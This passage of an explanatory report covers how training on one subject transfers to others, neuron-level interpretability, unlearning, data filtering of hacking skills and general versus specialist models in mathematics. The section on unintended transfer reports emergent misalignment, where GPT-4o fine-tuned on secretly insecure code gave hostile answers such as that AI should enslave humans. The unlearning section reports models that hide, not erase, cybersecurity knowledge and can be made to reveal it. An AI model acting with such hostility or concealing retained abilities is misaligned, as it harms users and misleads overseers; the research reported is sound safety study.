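Some of the transfer that Huan and colleagues found depends on how they tested the untrained model. Their base model scored 10.7% on a planning test and 65.4% after reinforcement learning, a gain of almost 55 points. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model with a different procedure and measured 54.3% before mathematics training and 66.1% after it. Their final score was almost the same, but the gain was only about 12 points.

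### The order of subjects

Training on a second subject can undo what a model learned from the first. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on science alone, it scored 38% in science. When they trained it on mathematics and then science, it scored 41% in science and 83% in mathematics. When they reversed the order, it scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science, about what guessing would give.

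When a model was trained on three subjects one after another, the average score depended on the order, ranging from 56% for science, then mathematics, then logic to 70% for logic, then mathematics, then science. Mixing all three subjects throughout training gave 72%, better than any order. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that a model trained on all six of their subjects together did about as well in each as a model trained on that subject alone, and sometimes better. Mixing works partly because the model keeps training on every subject. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), a study of whether models change their minds when evidence is withdrawn, found that training without earlier examples sometimes caused forgetting.

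The difficulty of the training problems can also affect what carries over. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on only harder mathematics problems, rather than a mix of difficulties, raised accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition from 16% to 22% but lowered it on an easy programming test from 82% to 73%. A company might accept that loss in a model built only for mathematics, but probably not in a general assistant.

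### The same training, two different models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen with 14 billion parameters and Google's Gemma with 12 billion, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. (This is not the Cheng who wrote the study of six subjects.) They then gave both models four mathematics tests and 14 others. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
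|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Programming contests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Health-care exams | 36.1 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

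On eight of the 14 other tests, one model improved while the other got worse, though a few of these changes were tiny. Both models got worse at following instructions, spotting false answers and refusing harmful requests. Their performance in medicine hardly changed, which is discouraging for a health ministry that hopes to benefit from progress in mathematics.

The different results may reflect how much training each model had already received, as well as which company made it. Qwen was a base model, whereas Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to answer. Gemma also improved little in mathematics itself.

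The researchers compared Qwen's solutions before and after training. Each version answered 240 questions 16 times, and another AI model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used a fast search through a sorted list in all 16 answers. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original's 16 attempts. Some of those strategies may be new, but others may have been too rare to appear in so small a sample.

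### How training could change which strategy a model selects

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which the AI first selects a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the AI more likely to select strategies that work on the training problems. The AI also becomes more likely to select them on other problems it treats as similar, whether or not the strategies work there.

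In the simplest version, training removes all but the best-supported strategies, and those that remain keep their relative probabilities. The chance of selecting a strategy that works on a new problem is then:

Success after training = probability of strategies that are kept and work / probability of all kept strategies

Suppose a base model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training keeps only B and C. Before training, B and C had a combined probability of 0.5. Dividing each one's original probability by that total gives B a new probability of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and C a new probability of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

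| New problem | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only A solves it | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only B solves it | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Only C solves it | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A or B solves it | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The model has learned no new strategy, but it looks more capable on problems that need strategy B or C and seems to have lost the ability to solve those that need A.

The same training could help one model and hurt another. In a second example, there is a fourth strategy, D, and either A or B can solve the problem. Training again keeps only B and C. If a model starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for A to D, it mostly loses A, which works, so its success rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5. If another starts with 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, it mostly loses D, which doesn't work, so its success rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

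The theory would also explain why imitation causes more forgetting. Reinforcement learning can reward every strategy that reaches the right answer, but imitation teaches only the strategies in the examples. If the teacher always uses C, the student in the first example also loses B. Cheng, Huang and colleagues had both of their models imitate mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. Qwen got worse on ten of the 14 other tests and Gemma on all 14, as we would expect if Qwen's habits were closer to its teacher's. But both models scored exactly zero on a yes-or-no test, far below what random guessing would score, so they had evidently stopped giving answers in the required form.

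These calculations depend on strong assumptions. The model selects one strategy from a fixed list before it starts a problem and cannot switch, although people and real models do change strategy partway through. The examples assume that a suitable strategy always succeeds. The theory also assumes that the training problems are unrelated, that the model can fit them perfectly, and that training runs to its end with only a vanishingly small penalty for changing the model. Real training stops earlier, so A would become rare before it disappeared.

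Some of the failures do not look like a poor choice of reasoning strategy either. In one test, Qwen had to request facts about axolotls from a software tool. Before training, it made one correct request and stopped. After training, it made the same request, then invented more of the conversation and repeated the request, which counted as a failure. One could count "stop after one request" as a strategy, but a definition that loose would let the theory explain almost any result afterwards. The theory would be more convincing if it could predict, before training, which tests will improve.

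Giving a model many attempts at each problem is another way to look for lost strategies. On a competition with 30 mathematics problems, training roughly doubled Qwen's success rate on a single try, from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 tries at each problem, the original model solved 27 problems at least once and the trained model only 25. On the following year's competition, the trained model solved 25 and the original 23. These two-problem differences are too small to be reliable. On a planning task that Qwen had rarely solved before, training raised the success rate on a single try from 4% to 10%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a rare success common enough to notice, even if it teaches the model nothing new.

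### Transfer in pretraining

Code makes up roughly 10% to 30% of pretraining text. Many researchers have believed that it teaches models to reason as well as to program. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual explanation, that code is logical, builds large structures from small parts and is less ambiguous than ordinary language.

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, with and without pure code. The models trained with code were much better at programming but scored 14% lower on mathematics on average. The loss was concentrated in hard problems. Scores on school arithmetic hardly changed, while scores on olympiad problems fell by 47%.

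The total amount of text was the same in both cases, so leaving out code made room for more mathematics and other text. The experiment shows that a page of pure code was less useful for learning mathematics than the text that would have replaced it. It does not show that training on code damages mathematical ability. Developers care about this comparison because their training budgets are limited.

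In both versions, Zhao and colleagues also kept text that mixes code with explanations. They suspect that this mixed text produced the benefits that earlier researchers credited to code in general. When they replaced some ordinary mathematics text with examples that set out each step clearly, mathematics scores rose by 18% on average and programming scores fell by only about 1%. Transfer may therefore depend more on whether the text includes step-by-step reasoning than on its subject.

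Mathematics text also had mixed effects on programming. It raised scores in one programming competition by 37%, but lowered them by 17% on a test of predicting what code will do. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for common sense. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on a higher proportion of code did worse on questions about the physical world but better on questions about social situations. That comparison covered only three proportions of code.

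The most detailed measurements are for languages. For *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Languages that share a script or family, such as Spanish and Portuguese, benefited most from training on one another. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages they compared. But between unrelated languages, the benefit often went only one way.

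Languages share the model's limited capacity, so adding more can make it worse at each one. To serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text. If the languages neither helped nor hindered one another, the developer would need four times as much text. Each language therefore needs about 32% less text than before, which could be very valuable for languages with few books or websites.

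The saving in computing power is much smaller. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model, so 2.74 times the text and 1.4 times the model size require about 3.8 times the computing power. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would require four times the original amount. In Barnett's formula for the cost of automating many tasks, this corresponds to a shared fraction of only about 5%, far below the 99% he needed for everything to become possible at once. But Longpre and colleagues measured how well models predict text in each language, and facts and methods of reasoning may carry over between languages more easily than grammar and vocabulary do.

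Transfer also helps less when a developer has plenty of data. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on one language with models first trained on many. The multilingual models started ahead, but the single-language models overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

### Transfer that nobody intended

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant put security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

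The researchers then changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the broad change in behaviour disappeared. The model had apparently learned from the deception, not just from the flawed code. One possible explanation, similar to the account of strategies, is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and the deceptive examples make it more likely to act like a malicious one.

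Training on material other than code can have the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, even in a model with half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the change.

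Ordinary training data can shift a model's values too. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), fine-tuning on programming examples raised a model's score on a test of compassion for animals by 8 points in English and 10 in other languages, while fine-tuning on general helpful answers lowered it. A company that measured only programming and helpfulness would have missed both changes.

These results support the idea that a model's abilities and behaviour are connected, but not always in useful ways. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records might also change how the model answers questions about money or politics.

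### What small models can tell us about large ones

Leading developers do not publish versions of their best models trained on one subject at a time, so the evidence comes from experiments on smaller models. In these experiments, training on one subject has improved or worsened performance on others, depending on the starting model. Mathematics training therefore improves general reasoning in some cases but not in others.

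The size of these effects is much harder to estimate for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. They have already had reinforcement learning in many subjects, so they have little left to learn about how to present an answer. If learning to present answers accounts for much of the transfer in base models, frontier models should gain less. Companies also tend to train on many subjects together, which reduced interference in the small experiments. Longpre and colleagues found that the penalty for adding languages shrinks as models grow, so experiments on small models may also overstate the conflict between subjects.

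Relying on Qwen is also a problem because almost any training may raise its mathematics score. Cheng, Hao and colleagues describe earlier work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong, while other families of models improved much less. A gain in mathematics after training Qwen on logic may therefore have little to do with the logic.

Even two experiments with the same model can produce conflicting results. Huan and colleagues used the same Qwen base model as Cheng, Huang and colleagues, and both teams drew their problems from the same mathematics collection. In Huan's experiment, the model's score for following instructions rose from 69% to 70%, and its score for spotting false answers rose from 36% to 41%. In Cheng and Huang's experiment, these scores fell from 66% to 60% and from 36% to 29%. The teams used different training and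 testing procedures, so a company's own procedures might well produce another result.

Forecasts of transfer are less reliable than forecasts of progress within a subject. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training to predict scores up to step 350. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning. Almost all the tests in these experiments have answers that a program can check, so they provide very little evidence about whether a model trained on mathematics would become better at running a school or comforting a patient.

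## Can a model's abilities be separated from one another?

Training experiments show whether teaching a model one subject changes its performance in another, but not which parts of the network the two subjects share. If arithmetic, French and hacking each depended on separate parts, developers could improve or remove one without affecting the rest, but if they depend on the same parts, changing one would probably change the others.

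### A store of small tricks

Some people doubt that even a single model has a unifying inner structure. On this view, a model is a huge store of separate tricks and looks generally intelligent only because it has so many.

The best-known evidence comes from simple sums. At school, people learn a procedure that works for numbers of any length: add the units, carry if necessary, then add the tens. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a procedure in language models and instead found a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons, the network's calculating units, each applied a rough rule of thumb. One neuron, for example, made answers between 4 and 6 more likely.

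Rules like this can together give an exact answer. Suppose that for 47 + 36, one rule favours answers in the eighties and another favours answers ending in 3. Only 83 fits both, though neither rule computes the whole sum. Twenty such rules, ten for each digit, would be enough to pick out any answer below 100. This is close to Hanson's picture of intelligence as a large collection of specific tools.

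Vafa and colleagues (2025) found something similar in physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. Newton's law also carries over to problems that Kepler's ellipses cannot solve, such as the motion of tides and cannonballs.

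Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits, and it predicted them accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on the planet at each point. It got the other forces wrong, and the formula that best fitted its answers made no physical sense. A model that had already learned something like Newton's law should have needed only a few examples to get those forces right.

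A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), notes that the law did not emerge even after training on 20 billion tokens. It examines the role of inductive biases, the kinds of pattern that a network's design makes it favour. The failure to learn the law may therefore reflect a weakness of one design and not of neural networks in general. The orbit model was also trained only on orbits, whereas a chatbot's training data includes physics textbooks. Similarly, the arithmetic study examined models that had to answer immediately, while a reasoning model can write out the procedure taught in school line by line.

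### Tricks that several tasks share

A model could be a collection of tricks and still use the same tricks for many tasks. Thomson used this idea to explain why people who score well on one test tend to score well on others.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features (patterns of internal activity that represent concepts) for smallness and for opposites in all three languages. It used different features to choose a word in the right language. Better training on opposites in English could therefore help in Chinese too.

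The same researchers looked at addition and found two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit, which is much like a bag of heuristics. But a feature that was active when the model added a 6 to a 9 was also active when it predicted the year in a journal citation, because that year equals the volume number plus the year before the journal began. Two very different tasks therefore used the same small part of the model, even though it had no general procedure for addition.

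Fine-tuning also seems to rely on existing parts of a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Some of the fine-tuned models had become broadly hostile or harmful after narrow training, like the one that learned to write insecure code. If narrow training strengthens a neuron that many tasks already use, it could change the model's behaviour in all of them.

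However, explanations of what happens inside networks need careful testing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that common methods for explaining AI models can likewise produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. One way to go beyond such explanations is to remove parts of a network and see which skills remain.

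### Can a network learn one skill alone?

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked in *On the creation of narrow AI* whether developers could build AI systems that are very good at one thing and bad at everything else. They saw two possible obstacles. A network might be unable to learn a narrow skill without learning others first, and a general network's skills might be too entangled to separate.

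They studied the first obstacle with an artificial task called parity. The network receives a string of 0s and 1s and has to determine whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd or even. It has to learn which positions matter. Each skill has its own positions, and extra digits at the start of the string indicate which skill to use. If they indicate several skills, the network has to count the 1s at all of those skills' positions together.

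In a small version, skill A could use the first three digits and skill B the last three:

| Input | Skill A | Skill B | A and B combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 100 | two 1s, so 0 | one 1, so 1 | three 1s, so 1 |
| 111 010 | three 1s, so 1 | one 1, so 1 | four 1s, so 0 |
| 000 110 | no 1s, so 0 | two 1s, so 0 | two 1s, so 0 |

The combined answer is 1 exactly when the answers for A and B differ, so a network that has learned both simple skills only has to compare two digits.

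The strings in the experiment had 64 digits. Each of the four simple skills used four positions, and the combined skill used all 16 of those positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of all five skills, and 27 learned the combined skill within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the combined skill alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though only a fifth of the first group's examples were of the combined skill.

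Parity is hard to learn because a partly correct solution does no better than guessing. A network that counts correctly at 15 of the 16 positions is still right only half the time, so training gets almost no signal about how to improve. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Networks do not try every combination, but these numbers give a rough idea of how much easier the simple skills are to find.

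Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks worked out the simple skills in their first layer and combined the answers in the second. Networks with only one such layer did worse, as this explanation would predict. Only 19 of 40 learned the combined skill, and those 19 took much longer.

If real skills depend on one another like this, a company that wanted a model only for tax law might still have to teach it many other things. General-purpose models would have an advantage even for buyers who need only one skill. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from large collections of text. Parity is also an extreme case, because partial knowledge helps with most real skills, such as speaking French.

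### Cutting out one skill

To study the second obstacle, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated groups of parity skills, each with three simple skills and their combination. They then tried to keep one combined skill and delete the other by pruning, which means removing neurons. They started with the neurons whose removal least changed the error on the wanted skill. If the two skills had used different neurons, this would have deleted the unwanted one cleanly.

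Pruning neurons often quickly reduced performance on the wanted skill, though a short period of retraining could restore it. After the researchers had removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, retraining could often bring back some of the unwanted skill too. The retraining was too short to teach either skill from scratch, so traces of the unwanted skill must have survived. The degree of entanglement varied between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and in some of them pruning did remove the unwanted skill.

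Ordinary training gives a network no reason to keep its skills in separate neurons. Michaud and colleagues supplied one through regularisation, which adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce. Their penalty was:

Penalty = sum, over all neurons, of √(sum of the squares of the neuron's weights)

A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the penalty, while a neuron whose weights are all zero adds nothing. A neuron with nonzero weights therefore has to reduce the error by enough to offset its penalty. The researchers trained the networks with this penalty for another 10,000 steps on the wanted skill alone. Afterwards they could remove more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted one no matter how many neurons they removed. The skills could therefore be separated, but doing so took extra training.

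Michaud and colleagues also tried pruning on less artificial tasks. When they needed a small network to recognise only even handwritten digits, cutting down a general digit-recognition network worked better than training a new one. They also removed neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and retrained what was left on Python code. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned model predicted Python better than a model trained from scratch or one trained to imitate a larger Llama.

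However, it hardly mattered which neurons were removed. After some retraining, a model that had lost neurons at random did about as well as one that had lost the neurons least important for Python. Llama therefore did not seem to have one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else. The pruning method was simple, so a more sophisticated one might still find such a division. Michaud and colleagues also did not test how much the pruned models had forgotten about other subjects, so the experiment shows that a general model is a good starting point for a narrow one, but not that the pruned model is truly narrow.

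They connect these experiments to the dispute about what general ability is. If it comes from many circuits for particular tasks, developers should be able to move the ones they want into a small specialised model. If it comes from a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one could be much harder to build.

### Neurons with one job

Until recently, most researchers thought individual neurons were too confusing to study. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for understanding a network. In one famous example, a neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to sort the first network's activity into features that are easier to understand.

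Several studies in 2026 supported using neurons as a unit for analyzing models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's calculations can be described about as compactly with neurons as with features from autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He and his colleagues do not yet understand another 2% to 4%.

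Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks many neurons look confusing because their roles broaden during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". His percentages depend on how weak a response he counts and how broadly he defines a role, and he warns against relying on a single number.

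Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what makes it active. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people can so far explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

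Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with one job may serve several abilities, so developers can't necessarily remove one ability by removing the neuron. Part 1 of the Anthropic study gives an example from a Llama model, where one neuron makes the word "John" more likely in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the Gospel writer John. Removing the neuron to make the model worse at hacking could also make it worse at discussing the Bible.

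Abilities also involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make a model get even one fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Removing a whole profession's knowledge would mean dealing with thousands of facts, many of which other professions also use.

A model may need only a few of its neurons at any one moment. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the active parts of a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But the model needs different neurons for different words, so a whole subject may still involve many of them. If each word used a random 8% of a model's neurons, a passage of 50 words would use about 98% of them at some point. The true figure would be lower if, as seems likely, related words share neurons.

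Larger models also use more neurons per word, but a smaller share of their total. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons to stay within that limit and the largest had to keep 21.5%, which was about twenty times as many neurons.

The Qwen model in the study by Tigges and colleagues is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts at a time. Each expert is a block of neurons. Training determines what it does, and it need not specialise in a subject such as medicine or law. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found that texts on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The choice of expert depended more on features of the text, such as indentation in computer code. Later that year,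 OLMoE's developers found that some experts in their model, which has many more and smaller ones, handled scientific papers far more often than chance would predict. Experts can therefore specialise by subject to some extent, but they are usually not separate enough for a developer to remove one subject by removing one expert.

### Forgotten or only hidden

Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model often use unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model forget it. Successful unlearning would be strong evidence that abilities are separable. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested models that had been trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

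凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* ("Anthropic exposes AI's fake forgetting", 2026), a Chinese news report, says the researchers tested the models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. After unlearning, some models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

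Some unlearning methods seem to turn cybersecurity text into a trigger that disrupts the model's calculations. Others let the model compute the answer and then suppress it in the last few layers. In some models with about 460,000 neurons, restoring a few dozen to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again. Two methods shifted the model's internal activity in one consistent direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

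Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) similarly reports that models that pass a standard test of forgetting can still reveal the information when researchers change the questions and use strategic prompts.

A model's behaviours seem easier to separate from one another than its areas of knowledge are. Separating behaviours may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own computers and controls what users can do with it. It is much less useful when the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model or change its neurons.

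### Leaving hacking out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep a skill out of a model from the start. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with hacking in October 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want a freely available model to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

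*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at hacking as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the public version, it removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

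Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without it | 81% |

The version with the material gained 57.2 points over K3, and the version without it gained 47.7, so about 83% of the improvement remained. The removal had a larger effect when measured by failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Either way, most of the new hacking ability did not depend on the material Moonshot removed.

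The most likely explanation is that general progress in programming also improved hacking ability. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, understand how it uses memory, try something and correct mistakes, and a good programmer does most of this every day. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, carried out jointly across hundreds of fields, and reports gains in all of them.

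But the comparison cannot show how much each kind of training contributed. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. As in the experiments on mathematics, reinforcement learning may have made rare successes more common without teaching the model much new. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some relevant material. Because hacking is so similar to programming, the result is weak evidence about less similar abilities, such as programming and medicine.

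Hacking ability does not always keep up with general ability, as K3 shows. It came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in hacking and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. British and American government institutes tested it on ExploitBench, which NIST, the American standards agency, describes as a test of how far a model can get in exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A buyer or regulator who looked only at the popular benchmarks would have greatly overestimated K3's skill at hacking.

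Skills within hacking seem more closely connected. The Chinese company Z.ai rewarded its model GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, and the model became better at finding them, as intended. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws improved more than its designers had expected.

Filtering may work better for knowledge that few other tasks need. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data stripped of text related to biological weapons. The models did poorly on questions about that subject and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the material, even after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. However, the models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. Their general ability to read and reason about biology was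 intact, and a developer could hardly remove that ability without also ruining the model for medical research.

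## Do general models beat systems built for one field?

If much of what a model learns in one subject helps in others, a general-purpose model should be able to match a specialised system, one designed or trained for a single field. General models now usually outperform specialised systems in mostly text-based work, but specialised systems still lead in fields such as protein structure and weather forecasting.

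Comparisons between general and specialised systems are easy to get wrong. A general model from 2026 will probably beat a specialised one from 2023 even if specialising is the better approach, because its developers had better chips and methods. A specialised system may also be built around a general model, with added software for one job.

### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives top secondary-school students six problems over two days. Each problem is worth seven points and needs a written proof that can run to several pages, according to Scientific American.

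In July 2024, DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Together they earned 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

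A year later, two general models, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model, each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's model used no tools, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* contrasts it with AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind built only for mathematics. OpenAI's core team was three researchers, whose final push took two months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

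Both models had been prepared for the contest, though. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google's account of what it added to its general model: reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, a collection of high-quality solutions, and some general hints on how to approach olympiad problems.

OpenAI's researchers said their model was not specific to the olympiad and relied on general techniques. But a general technique can still involve a lot of mathematical training, since developers using reinforcement learning have to choose which problems to train the model on. The 2025 results show that olympiad mathematics no longer needs its own network or a formal language. They are much weaker evidence that learning law or French made these models better at mathematics.

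### From contests to open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions, whereas research problems may not. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, with staff guiding the model by hand. OpenAI judged in *First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of the model's ten proofs were probably correct.

Eight months later, OpenAI's AI needed much less guidance. In October 2026 the company published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the papers to an "internal frontier model". Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

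According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems it tried. Each result took about three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, much less than paying a mathematician for a year.

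The results also cover most broad areas of mathematics, whereas in 2024 DeepMind needed a separate specialist system for geometry, and its specialist systems could not do combinatorics. In mathematics, at least, one model now does work that used to need several.

It is harder to say how specialised this model was. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot check how much mathematical advice the other prompts contained. The name "internal frontier model" also doesn't show how much of its training was mathematical. One of the strongest results, on where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more than three hours of computing.

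That function is the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. In November, Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026).

DeepMind used more elaborate software for a result it published on 2 December 2026. A whole number can be split into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in some larger number systems. An object called the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted several statistics of these groups. One prediction was that the class groups of number systems called imaginary quadratic fields contain, on average, exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证*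 (2026), a Chinese news report, says that mathematicians proved the matching statement for three in 1971 but then made no comparable progress on five.

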